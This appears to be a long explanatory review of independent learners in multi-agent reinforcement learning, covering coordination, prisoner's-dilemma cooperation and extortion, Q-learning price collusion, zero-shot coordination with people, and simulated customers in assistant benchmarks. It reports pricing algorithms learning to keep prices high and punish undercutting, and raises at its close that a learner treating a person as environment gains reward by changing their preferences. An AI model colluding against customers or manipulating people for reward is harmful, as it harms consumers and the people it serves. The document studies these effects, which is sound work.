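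Yamaguchi attributes the collapse to drift in each agent's induced transition function as the others update their policies. Stale records are unlikely to be the cause in the most crowded setting, because the replay buffer there held only about two episodes. But the success measure also gets stricter as agents are added, because every agent must arrive. If each agent independently arrived 95 percent of the time, a group of 8 would succeed in 66 percent of episodes and a group of 32 in 19 percent. Crowded agents also block each other. The experiment had no jointly trained team on the same grids for comparison, so it cannot separate the performance lost by ignoring teammates from the difficulty of the task. The agents shared one network here, too.

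### Teams of language models

Developers of language-model teams face the same choice with much more expensive agents. They can train several models together, update them one at a time, or freeze all but one, as Moonshot AI does.

*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of systems that search for and synthesize information, describes both joint training and training one component at a time. In MHGPO, which is trained jointly, a single network rewrites the query, ranks the results and writes the answer, with different instructions for each role. All three roles receive the reward for the final answer. Optimas instead updates one component at a time, using a local reward that its designers align with the overall goal. The survey credits Optimas with consistent gains and recommends its approach where joint training is brittle or costly.

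Joint training can be brittle. Many of these systems use GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several attempts at the same task instead of using a critic. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* reports that naive joint training with GRPO fails, and that scaling the feedback separately for each agent fixes it. The survey describes separate updates guided by a central critic as the most expressive option and the one that takes the most engineering. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) contrasts two recent systems, MAGRPO, which trains its models on a joint reward without a critic, and MAAC, which uses a centralized critic.

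These descriptions compare the resources training requires and its stability, but they do not establish whether jointly trained models work better together than the same models trained one at a time with the same amount of computation. Such systems can most easily demonstrate a gain over an untrained team, but that gain could occur whether or not joint training is better.

### A comparison that could settle it

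A fair test would keep the learning algorithm, network, data and tuning effort the same, and separately vary whether agents share parameters, what the critic sees, and whether one controller or several agents choose the actions. Most existing studies change two or more of these together. The IPPO and MAPPO papers come closest to a fair test, but they hardly tested agents with separate networks.

The tasks should have a known best result, as the maintenance problems do, and let researchers adjust the penalty for miscoordination, the amount of hidden information and the team size. If IPPO with separate networks stayed near the optimum as all three increased, the case for ignoring teammates would be very strong. If it fell behind MAPPO only as more information became hidden, agents would need better information during training but not a model of their teammates. If both fell equally far behind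 a single controller, as they nearly did in the maintenance study, designers should focus less on the critic and more on letting agents communicate or agree on their actions beforehand.

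## What do independent learners do when their interests conflict?

Agents with separate rewards can do badly even when they coordinate well, because what helps one may hurt another. In the prisoner's dilemma, independent learners often cooperate too little and all end up worse off. They can also cooperate too much, at the expense of others. In simulations, independent learners acting as sellers have kept prices high for their customers without being instructed to.

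### Why independent learners defect

In one simple version of the iterated, or repeated, prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Each player gets 1 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1.

Whether an agent gains by cooperating depends on how strongly its partner responds. Suppose the partner reacts only to the agent's last move, and let $r$ be the amount by which cooperating raises the probability that the partner cooperates in the next round. Cooperating once lowers the agent's reward by 1 now and raises its expected reward in the next round by $2r$. If the agent hardly discounts future rewards, it gains by cooperating when $r$ is greater than one half.

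Two untrained learners act almost at random, regardless of what the other has just done, so $r$ is close to 0 and an agent loses about 1 each time it cooperates. Both therefore learn to defect. From then on, an agent that tries cooperating gets nothing back, because its partner has never learned to reciprocate.

Learners can reach better outcomes if they remember past rounds. A player that remembers one round has 16 deterministic strategies, and three of them can form an equilibrium when both players use the same one. The first always defects. The second, grim trigger, cooperates only after a round in which both players cooperated. The third, win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates after any round in which both made the same choice. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) studied Q-learners that have this memory and never stop exploring. Such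 learners keep moving between strategies, so the study measured how much time they spent in each pair of strategies. For some payoffs and learning settings, they spent most of their time in cooperative ones.

Meylahn and Schäfer explain this by arguing that some equilibria are harder to dislodge than others. Suppose each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and the player it exploits gets 0.5, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$. If both players use win-stay, lose-shift, a player that defects once gains 1 immediately but gets 1 instead of 3 in the next round. That loss of 2 is discounted to 1.8, so defecting leaves the player 0.8 worse off. A player that cooperates once with a constant defector loses only 0.5. A smaller error in the Q-values is therefore enough to upset mutual defection, so cooperation should last longer. A rule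 based on this comparison predicted quite accurately which kind of play would dominate in their simulations.

### Training with varied partners

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got independent learners to cooperate by changing whom the learners trained with. The games lasted 100 rounds and used the payoffs of 1, 0, 2 and −1 from the version above. Each learner had a small recurrent network, so its choices could depend on the whole game so far.

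A learner played half its games against another learner and half against a partner with a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy was a set of five random probabilities, one for cooperating in the first round and one for cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learner was not told which kind of partner it had.

Weis and colleagues tested two training methods. Advantage actor-critic, or A2C, is a standard single-agent algorithm, so these agents were independent learners in the ordinary sense. The other method, predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict the agent's next actions, observations and rewards. The agent uses this network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and then adjusts its action probabilities:

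$$\pi(a \mid h) \propto p(a \mid h)\, \exp\big(\beta\, \hat Q(h, a)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the history of the game, $p$ is the network's prediction of the agent's own next action, and $\hat Q$ is the simulated return. With $\beta = 0.01$, if one action's simulated return is 10 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other rises by only about 10 percent. The effect builds up because the network is retrained on the improved play over 30 phases. A PPI agent is not a plain independent learner, because its network also learns to predict the partner's moves.

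On average over ten runs, both PPI and A2C agents learned to cooperate with other learners. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies, both kinds of agent ended in mutual defection. For PPI, the network's initial training data also changed, from games between fixed strategies to random moves. The A2C agents had no such initial training, so their result is clearer evidence of the effect of removing the fixed strategies.

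Agents also defected when they were told at the start of each game whom they faced, and this extra information left them worse off. They received either a fixed partner's probabilities or a signal that the partner was a learner.

### From inference to extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues explain both results by a chain of effects, which they tested one step at a time. The chain begins with the fixed strategies. If a partner's reply depended only on the agent's last move, and its two probabilities were random, only one partner in eight would have an $r$ above one half. An agent should cooperate with those partners and exploit the rest, so it has to find out during the game which kind it is playing. PPI agents trained only against fixed strategies learned to do this, moving toward the best response within a single game. Their network weights stayed the same during the game and only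 their memory of it changed, which researchers call in-context learning.

An agent that adapts in this way is open to extortion, a type of strategy William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. Suppose an extortioner cooperates with probability 0.8 after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. Each time the partner cooperates, it gives up 1 and gets back $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$ on average, for a net gain of 0.6. The extortioner receives 2 and gives up 0.8 on average, for a net gain of 1.2. The partner's best response is to cooperate every time, even though the extortioner gains twice as much.

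To test this step, Weis and colleagues froze an adaptive agent and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to take the larger share. It averaged a reward of about 0.9 per round with PPI and about 1.25 with A2C, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. The A2C agent's play was irregular, and they suggest that it had found a complicated weakness in its opponent.

Two extortioners cannot exploit each other for long. If both open by cooperating and then reciprocate with probability 0.8, each one's chance of cooperating falls to about 11 percent after ten rounds, and each earns a total of about 5 over a 100-round game. If one of them starts to reciprocate every time, its total rises to about 8. If both do, they cooperate throughout and earn 100 each. In this example, reciprocating more is profitable when the partner reciprocates more than half the time, as extortioners do, and unprofitable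 when the partner reciprocates less than half the time, as untrained learners do.

Weis and colleagues then trained pairs of extortioners against each other. The PPI pairs learned to cooperate. The A2C pairs moved toward cooperation at first, but in some of the five runs they fell back to mutual defection, which the paper attributes to unstable training.

This chain also explains why identifying the partner did harm. An agent that is told who its partner is does not need to adapt during the game, so another learner cannot use that adaptation to push the agent toward cooperation.

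Unlike LOLA agents, the A2C agents did not have to predict how their partners would learn. Their weight updates treated the partner as part of the environment, but their policies still responded to what the partner did. An independent learner can therefore learn to respond to its partners if it has memory and its training partners differ, because responding earns more reward.

The evidence for the full chain is weaker than the evidence for cooperation. The separate experiments show that each step can happen, but not that these steps caused the cooperation in mixed training. As the explanation predicts, learners early in mixed training did try to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more later in the game. Weis and colleagues also searched over A2C's settings and reported the best ones, so their results don't show how often an arbitrary independent learner would cooperate.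 Someone also had to supply the varied partners, which two agents that learn only from each other would not have.

### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Competing sellers face a similar dilemma. Each can gain customers by undercutting the others, but all earn more if none of them does. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested what independent Q-learners do in this position.

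In their main experiment, two firms sell similar but not identical products and set prices simultaneously. A lower price attracts more customers but doesn't capture the whole market. Each unit costs 1 to make. If both firms maximize their own profit in a single round, they charge about 1.47, while a monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92. Each algorithm chooses among 15 prices and remembers both firms' last prices, so it has 225 states and 3,375 Q-values. The state includes the rival's last price, but the algorithm has no model of how the rival chooses its next one.

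The algorithms start by choosing prices at random and explore less and less. A run ends when neither firm's strategy has changed for 100,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{actual profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit} - \text{competitive profit}}$$

A gain of 0 percent means competitive profits and 100 percent means monopoly profits. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, with 1,000 runs of each, the average gain was between 70 and 90 percent. In the combination examined most closely it was 85 percent, so each firm earned about 44 percent more than it would have under competition.

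High prices alone could mean that the algorithms had learned badly, so Calvano and colleagues checked whether either firm could do better. In about half the runs, both firms were playing exact best responses to each other along the path they followed, and in the rest they were usually very close to doing so.

They also forced one firm to cut its price for a single round. The other firm typically responded with a cut of its own, and both then returned to their old prices over five to seven rounds. The losses from this price war made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. After small cuts, both firms' prices fell even further in the next round before recovering, which makes sense as a punishment but would not happen if the system merely drifted back to its usual prices.

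The effect weakened under less favorable conditions but did not disappear. The profit gain was 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four. The gain was 71 percent when one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's, and just under 60 percent when a competitor entered and left at random.

Two further tests support the idea that the firms were using punishment. One removed the firms' memory, without which they cannot punish, and the other had them put little weight on future profits, so that punishment would not deter them. Prices were close to competitive in both. With a discount factor of 0.35, for instance, the profit gain was 16 percent, and about 12 percentage points of that could be due to the gaps between available prices.

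### Punishment or error?

Other researchers have found ways for independent learners to reach high prices without punishment. Economists call collusion genuine when rewards and punishments keep prices high, and spurious when sellers have failed to discover that undercutting would be more profitable.

Banchio and Mantegazza, in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, identify a mechanism that works even for Q-learners with no memory of past rounds. It depends on each agent updating its estimate of an action's value only when it takes that action. Suppose two such agents are cooperating in the version of the prisoner's dilemma above, so each values cooperation at about 1. Occasional experiments with defection pay 2, so both agents' estimates for defection rise. Once one agent switches to defecting, the other soon follows. Both now earn 0, and their estimates for defection fall.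 They rarely try cooperation while defecting, so they still value it at close to 1, its value when the partner was cooperating. Cooperation soon looks better than defection again, and both switch back at nearly the same time.

The agents explore independently, but their errors are correlated because each agent's rewards depend on what both do. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. They prove that the coupling disappears if an agent updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed. It can do this by taking larger steps for actions it seldom tries, the same correction that helps independent learners in zero-sum games. The agents then learn to avoid any action that is always worse than another.

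*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) proves that firms can also get stuck at a high price. The firms start with every Q-value at zero and explore for a limited time. If they all happen to charge the same high price throughout that period, its value rises while the values of lower prices stay at zero. The firms then keep that price forever because they never learned that undercutting is profitable. They can get stuck at the competitive price in the same way, so the final price depends on chance.

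This proves that such lock-in is possible, but not that it is common. The proof's lower bound on its probability comes from a single path on which every firm picks the same price in every exploratory round. With two firms and 15 prices, the chance of this in the first round alone is 1 in 225. Chica and colleagues also give conditions under which the learned Q-values lead to genuine punishment, so their theory allows both kinds of collusion.

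In 2023, Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin criticized the simulations, attributing the seemingly collusive outcomes to imperfect exploration. As Meylahn and Schäfer summarize the argument, vanishing exploration causes the cooperation, and what looks like a punishment scheme may be an artifact of how the algorithms learned. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, a 2025 survey by Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, reports later work in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, a reply to other critics, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues maintain that algorithms of their type learn genuinely collusive strategies when they explore at random.

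Neither side's explanation covers all the results. Spontaneous coupling cannot easily explain the main experiment by Calvano and colleagues, because coupling needs no memory, yet their firms without memory priced almost competitively. The forced price cuts show how the firms respond once they have finished learning, but they don't show that punishment raised prices in the first place. Meylahn and Schäfer's results count against the claim that cooperation requires exploration to fade away, although they come from a game with two actions instead of 15 prices. It now seems clear that both genuine and spurious collusion can occur, and that memory, exploration and the way an algorithm updates its estimates help determine which one does.

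### Speed and the choice of algorithm

Even if the collusion is genuine, it may take too long to matter. With typical settings, the algorithms in Calvano and colleagues' study needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which is about 97 years if prices change once an hour.

In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used a newer algorithm, soft actor-critic, in the same simulated market. It uses neural networks, so each observation also updates its estimates for similar prices. Prices rose above the competitive level within 50,000 rounds, which is just under six years if prices change hourly. In 36 percent of tests, a one-round price cut was unprofitable because of the rival's response.

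The average profit gain was only about 30 percent, less than the roughly 40 percent that firms would have gained by choosing prices uniformly at random. The share of unprofitable price cuts can't be read as a measure of collusion, because it was higher early in training, at 41 percent after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still nearly competitive. But when a price cut was profitable, it typically raised profits by only hundredths of a percent, so a firm would have had little reason to make it.

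Frick also tried PPO, the algorithm behind IPPO. It reached high prices faster than anything else in the study, with profit gains above 80 percent in about 5,000 rounds, or seven months of hourly price changes. But the collusion was clearly spurious, because PPO charged high prices whatever its rival did. A rival that noticed could undercut it without being punished.

Firms choose their own algorithms, and they might not choose ones that behave like this. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) models that choice as a game. Two designers each pick a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor from 1,000 combinations, and their Q-learners then compete for 40,000 rounds. Each designer's payoff is its average profit over the whole period, including profits lost to exploration.

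This game had one equilibrium, in which both designers chose an exploration rate of about 0.28 and a discount factor of 0.22. Prices at that equilibrium were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. In the pairs of settings that led to more collusion, the two designers' choices were not best responses to each other, so a designer could gain by changing its own settings. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that strong collusion between algorithms requires their designers to coordinate, which would make such collusion much more like an ordinary cartel.

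Their result depends on the options available. Every combination of settings kept the exploration rate constant, but the firms in Calvano and colleagues' study explored less over time. The designers also had to know how each combination would perform against every other, which took 40 million simulated markets to estimate. Real firms don't have that information, and several might arrive at similar settings by using a vendor's defaults.

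### German gas stations

The best-known field evidence comes from German gas stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) compared stations' margins, the difference between their prices and their costs, before and after the stations adopted the software. Stations did not disclose when they adopted it, so the researchers inferred the date from sudden changes in behavior, such as more frequent price changes or faster responses to competitors. They classified a station as an adopter if at least two of four such markers changed within four weeks. About a fifth of stations qualified, most of them in the middle of 2017.

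Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted, on the theory that headquarters might help pay for the software. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, put the resulting increase in margins at roughly 15 percent, so a margin of 10 cents would become 11.5 cents. (An earlier draft by Assad and coauthors had lower figures, which some later papers still quote.)

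Stations with no local competitor did not see their margins rise after adopting the software, though they should have if it merely predicted demand better. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it, and then by almost 40 percent compared with markets where none did. Clark and Ershov add that stations in these markets became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately but no more likely to match an increase, which resembles punishment for cutting prices.

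This is good evidence that the software weakened competition, provided the brands that adopted it did not also make other changes that raised margins. It is much weaker evidence about independent learning, because the researchers could not see which program a station used or how it worked, and a programmer can write a rule that matches price cuts without any learning.

Competing stations may also have used the same program. Harrington (2024) points out that many stations across Germany adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. If a vendor's program combined data from several competitors, those stations were not independent learners. Plaintiffs in more than 20 American lawsuits similarly alleged that RealPage's software let landlords coordinate on higher rents. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities take a census of pricing software, which would show whether rivals use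 the same product.

The cause matters for regulation too. In most countries, sellers break the law if they agree to fix prices, but not if each separately installs software that learns to keep prices high. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them and flag any that punish price cuts. This test would probably catch the strategies that Calvano and colleagues found, but it would miss sellers that charge high prices unconditionally or through spontaneous coupling. To detect these sellers, a regulator would have to let the algorithms learn together and compare their prices with the competitive level.

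## Do the learned policies work with new partners and with people?

An agent that treats its partner as part of the environment learns the partner's habits the same way it learns where the walls are. Suppose two agents train together in the matching game and settle on the first action, while another pair, in a separate run, settles on the second. Each agent earns 10 a round with its own partner and nothing with an agent from the other pair, although the rules are the same. Replacing the partner changes the induced MDP, so a previously optimal policy may become useless.

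Researchers measure this weakness with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. If half of the runs settle on one action and half on the other, agents average 10 with the partners they trained with and about 5 in cross-play.

Joint training can have the same problem, because actors trained with a centralized critic still adapt to their particular teammates. A team trained with MAPPO may find a convention more reliably than independent learners do, but still fail with a new partner who follows a different one.

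Unfamiliar behavior from another agent does more harm in cooperative games than in competitive ones. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, an agent that plans for the worst case expects a payoff of 3 but gets 7 because its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, an agent that counts on its partner to choose well expects 8, but both get 1 because the partner makes a mistake. This helps explain why self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, produced champion Go players but often produces poor teammates.

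### Agents that coordinate without looking

*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) tested how much agents that train together learn about one another. In its Prediction Game, each of four agents picks one of four actions and predicts what the other three will pick. An agent sees only what its two neighbors did on the previous step, and all four share a reward for accurate predictions. The agents learned with IPPO and had separate networks. Some had a recurrent memory, some used only their current observation, and some were "blind", receiving no observations.

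The blind agents did almost as well as the others. Each agent had settled into a pattern of actions that its teammates could learn to predict without watching. Tessera and colleagues then replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed fixed rules, and the scores fell by about half:

| Agents | With training partners | With two fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and observations | 9.97 | 4.80 |
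| Observations only | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, with memory | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, without memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

An agent that still predicted its one remaining teammate perfectly but guessed at random about the two newcomers would be right half the time. The scores are therefore roughly what we would expect if the agents had learned nothing that helped them with new partners.

Next, Tessera and colleagues trained agents from scratch alongside two fixed partners. Each partner cycled through the four actions, repeating each one for a set number of steps (1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, for example), and started every episode at a random point in the cycle. Memorizing a sequence no longer worked, because the learners had to find out where in its cycle each partner was. Agents with memory learned to do this, agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. The successful agents' actions also depended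 much more on what they had observed than before. Since the algorithm and networks hadn't changed, the difference from the earlier results came from the partners.

Common benchmarks may allow the same shortcut. Other researchers had already found that policies given only the time step could solve many maps in the original StarCraft challenge, so high win rates there are weak evidence that IPPO or MAPPO agents had learned to respond to their teammates. A newer version has random starting positions, and agents with memory far outperformed those without it. Tessera and colleagues tested only independent PPO, so their experiments don't show whether centralized critics lead to equally brittle conventions.

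### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues studied human partners in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they can easily block each other or do the same job twice. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and serve it for a shared reward of 20.

The researchers recorded pairs of people playing and trained a network to imitate their moves (behavior cloning). They then used PPO to train an agent with this model as its partner, treating the model as "part of the dynamics" of a single-agent problem. That problem is the induced MDP with an estimated human policy as the partner. For comparison, they trained other agents by self-play or in a population of three agents that learned together.

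Sixty people then played in five kitchens, and each person played with only one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model earned more reward than both others in three kitchens, and about as much as the better of them in the remaining two. Across all the kitchens, its advantage was statistically significant over self-play (p = 0.01) and over the population (p < 0.01). But Carroll and colleagues had left out 41 games in which people seemed to be obstructing or testing the agent. With those games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

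The self-play agents had learned habits that people did not share. In one kitchen they used only one of the two pots, and waited beside it while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen they always tried to go around in one direction, and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way.

Carroll and colleagues also tested a planning program that explicitly represented both cooks. It computed the best joint plan, took one step and replanned after its partner moved. The program did very well with a copy of itself and much worse with a simulated person, partly because it planned as if its partner would move optimally and the simulated person was much slower. Representing a partner as a separate decision-maker therefore doesn't help much if the representation is wrong.

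It is less clear whether the human data helped because it came from people. The imitation model behaved more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with it may simply have exposed the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but they conceded that self-play might work much better if the agent trained on a wide enough range of situations.

### Varied partners instead of human data

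Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the human model with a varied set of artificial partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains 32 agents separately through self-play and keeps three snapshots of each: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. The separately trained agents develop different conventions, and the snapshots differ in skill. A new agent then trains with partners drawn at random from these frozen snapshots.

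The new agent still treats its partner as part of the environment, but it has a memory and can learn to infer during play which partner it has. Varied opponents similarly led independent learners to adapt in the prisoner's dilemma.

In one study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games. Teams with the new agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a jointly trained population or an agent trained with a human model (p < 0.001 in each case). People also preferred the new agent as a partner, although their preference for it over the agent trained with a human model was only just significant (p = 0.047).

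Training with partners of varied skill was essential. In longer games with a simulated person, the pair averaged 10.6 deliveries when the agent had trained this way, but 4.7 when it had trained only with fully trained partners. Adding training partners helped up to a point. The average was 8.4 deliveries with 4 partners, 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128.

These results show that agents can beat self-play without human data, but such data may still help. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games between people in each kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues, and used half of the data to build the simulated person for testing. A better human model might have produced a stronger rival. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining varied partners with human data.

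*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with onions and tomatoes, in which a person may prefer to cook tomato soup. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners had varied in skill and convention but had all maximized the same reward, so the agent had probably never needed to accommodate such a preference.

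### Where the tests stand in 2026

Both methods are now mainly baselines for newer ones. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that more than 700 papers have used Overcooked to study coordination with new partners, but almost all of them test agents in the kitchens they trained in. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tried the kind of experiment that Carroll and colleagues had proposed. Jha's team used self-play to train agents on a very wide range of computer-generated tasks, and these agents outperformed those trained by competing methods when working with people.

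However, varying the tasks does not always prevent private conventions. Zhang and colleagues tested a foraging game in which two agents must reach the same goal. Self-play across many goal locations worked well in new locations with a familiar partner. When the partner was also new, it earned only about half as much as their own method, which varies both partners and locations.

That method trains six self-play agents across many generated kitchens, keeps early, middle and late snapshots of them, and trains a new agent with all of these snapshots as partners. The new agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which it can do well only by anticipating its partner's move. When Zhang and colleagues removed this prediction task, cross-play scores dropped. They could also predict better than chance, from the agent's internal memory, whether its partner was at an early, middle or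 late stage of training. The agent has no separate model of its partner, but it has learned to represent something about the partner because doing so improves its predictions.

The method scored significantly higher than five others, including Fictitious Co-Play, when 73 people played with each agent in two kitchens, even though its agent had never trained in either kitchen and four of the others had trained specifically for them. This is strong evidence for varying both partners and tasks during training, though only in short games with simple goals. The people also played the same cooking game throughout, so the study provides little evidence about whether a robot could help in a real kitchen.

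Scores with artificial partners are an imperfect guide to scores with people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports a study with 40 participants in which teams of a person and an agent generally scored lower than teams of two agents, partly because the participants' experience with the game varied. Methods could still rank in the same order even if they all scored lower with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) proposes a study to test whether cross-play rankings hold with human partners.

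### Assistants that practice on simulated customers

Developers of assistants built on language models also rely on artificial partners. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents, one language model plays the customer and another has to change an order or rebook a flight while following company rules. *UserProxyBench* (2026) notes that developers have begun to use such simulated users in reinforcement learning too. The simulated user then determines both what the assistant learns and how well the assistant appears to work.

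The customer in τ-bench can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone support task in which the customer can also act. The agent can look up an account or enable roaming, while the customer can check the phone's status bar or turn off airplane mode. Each can see things the other can't, and the test passes only if the phone works at the end. The paper models this as a stochastic game with partial observation and a shared reward.

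An agent that can solve a problem alone may fail to get someone else to solve it. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had to guide a simulated customer, instead of receiving a written description of the problem and controlling the phone itself, its success rate fell by 18 percentage points, to 34 percent. The success rate of o4-mini fell by 25 points, to 42 percent. Both models date from spring 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to what current assistants can do.

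Some of the drop has other causes. The written description also told the agent what would count as success, and the simulated customer sometimes made mistakes. Human reviewers found customer errors that made the task impossible in 3 of 50 telephone conversations, or 6 percent, which is too few to explain the whole drop. Such errors were more common in the older retail and airline tasks, at 12 and 13 percent of conversations.

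What an agent's instructions accomplish depends on how the customer carries them out. Suppose a repair takes five steps and nobody can correct a mistake. If a simulated customer carries out each step correctly 95 percent of the time, the repair succeeds 77 percent of the time. With a real customer who gets each step right 70 percent of the time, it succeeds only 17 percent of the time. An agent trained with the simulator would have little reason to learn to check each step. Barres and colleagues found a milder effect of this kind in which agents tended to do better when the simulated customer was an office administrator used to phones than when it was a retired librarian who knew little about them.

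### Simulated customers against real ones

Two studies in 2026 replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people, who worked through the benchmark's 165 tasks with an agent based on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people, and more often when most general-purpose models played the customer, up to 77.8 percent.

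The simulated customers made the agent's job easier because they tended to supply complete information at the start and rarely complained. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49 percent of its turns, compared with 15 percent for people, and 1 percent of its turns were short, compared with 29 percent of people's. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and four models built to simulate people did no better. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues told a simulator how real customers behave. Some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall resemblance to people declined.

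People's judgments of success also differed from the benchmark's. In 71 percent of the conversations that the automatic check marked as failures, the person thought the agent had succeeded. In a third of those it marked as successes, the person thought the agent had failed or only partly succeeded. A realistic simulated customer would therefore not be enough to train a good assistant if the reward stayed the same.

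Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the retail tasks. They grouped the tasks by how many times GPT-4o succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. With participants in the United States, GPT-4o succeeded 31 percent of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39 percent of the time on tasks where it had succeeded three times in five. Chance probably explains part of the gap on the hardest tasks, since an agent with a true success rate of 20 percent fails five times in a row about a third of the time.

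Comparisons between groups of people avoid that problem because every group drew from the same set of tasks. The agent succeeded 51 percent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 or over, the rates were 52 and 33 percent, though only 22 of them spoke African American Vernacular English. Testing with a single simulated customer does not show these differences. In a separate comparison on all 115 retail tasks, changing only the model that played the customer raised the agent's success rate from 67 to 76 percent.

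Both studies changed the customer during testing and kept the assistant the same. They show that testing with simulated customers can give misleading results about an assistant, but they don't measure how much worse an assistant becomes when it is trained with them. The Overcooked experiments are more direct evidence that training with the wrong partner hurts performance, though in a much simpler setting.

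*UserProxyBench* measures whether a simulated user follows its instructions. A simulator may reveal information it was supposed to withhold or end the conversation early, often without any effect on the agent's reward. Fixing these errors makes a test more consistent, but a simulator that follows its instructions perfectly can still behave unlike any real customer.

### A wrong model or a person who adapts

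An agent can fail with a person because its model of the person was wrong from the start, or because the model was right at first but the person then changed in response to the agent. Carroll and colleagues saw signs of both. In two kitchens, their imitation model matched human play poorly. Elsewhere, people learned the self-play agents' fixed routes and kept out of the way. Such adaptation can raise the team's score, and Carroll and colleagues suspect it is why self-play did less badly with real people than with simulated ones. Their own agent could not learn to take advantage of it because the human model it trained with never adapted.

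An average over a whole session cannot separate these errors. Suppose an agent's model predicts that a person will play the first action in the matching game 80 percent of the time. One person plays it 55 percent of the time throughout, and another drifts steadily from 80 to 30 percent. A standard measure of prediction error is the average of

$$-\log m(a \mid s)$$

where $m(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model gave to the action the person took. Using natural logarithms, both people produce an average error of 0.85. But the error for the steady person is about 0.85 from the beginning, while for the person who drifts it rises from 0.50 to 1.19. Carroll and colleagues used this measure to compare their models, but averaged it over all the games.

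A better test would freeze the agent, have each person play many games with it, and measure the model's prediction error in each game. A large error in the first game suggests that the model is wrong, while an error that starts low and grows suggests that the person is changing. People also improve with practice, so a control group should play the same number of games with other partners before meeting the agent. If the model predicts the control group just as badly, the cause is general practice, but if it fails only for people who practiced with this agent, they have adapted to it.

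Collecting more data from first encounters and retraining the agent should correct a wrong model. But retraining may not help for long with people who adapt, because they can adapt again to the retrained agent. The designer then needs a model of how people respond over time, which an agent could also use to influence them.

Researchers would have to record what people do as well as how the team scores. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved at Overcooked from one game to the next, while teams of a person and an agent stayed at about the same level. Yet over those games, the people working with an agent took over more of the deliveries and left more of the onions to the agent. A comparable test of assistants would follow the same customers over repeated conversations. Seshadri and colleagues gave each participant only four tasks, which is probably too few to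 show how people's habits change after months of using the same assistant.

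## Does counting a person as environment give an AI a reason to change that person?

If a learner treats a person as part of its environment, the person's beliefs, moods and preferences are part of the state. When the reward is a click or a thumbs-up, it depends on them, so changing them is another way to get reward. A reinforcement learning algorithm has no built-in distinction between changing someone's preferences and moving a box.

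### Preferences as part of the state

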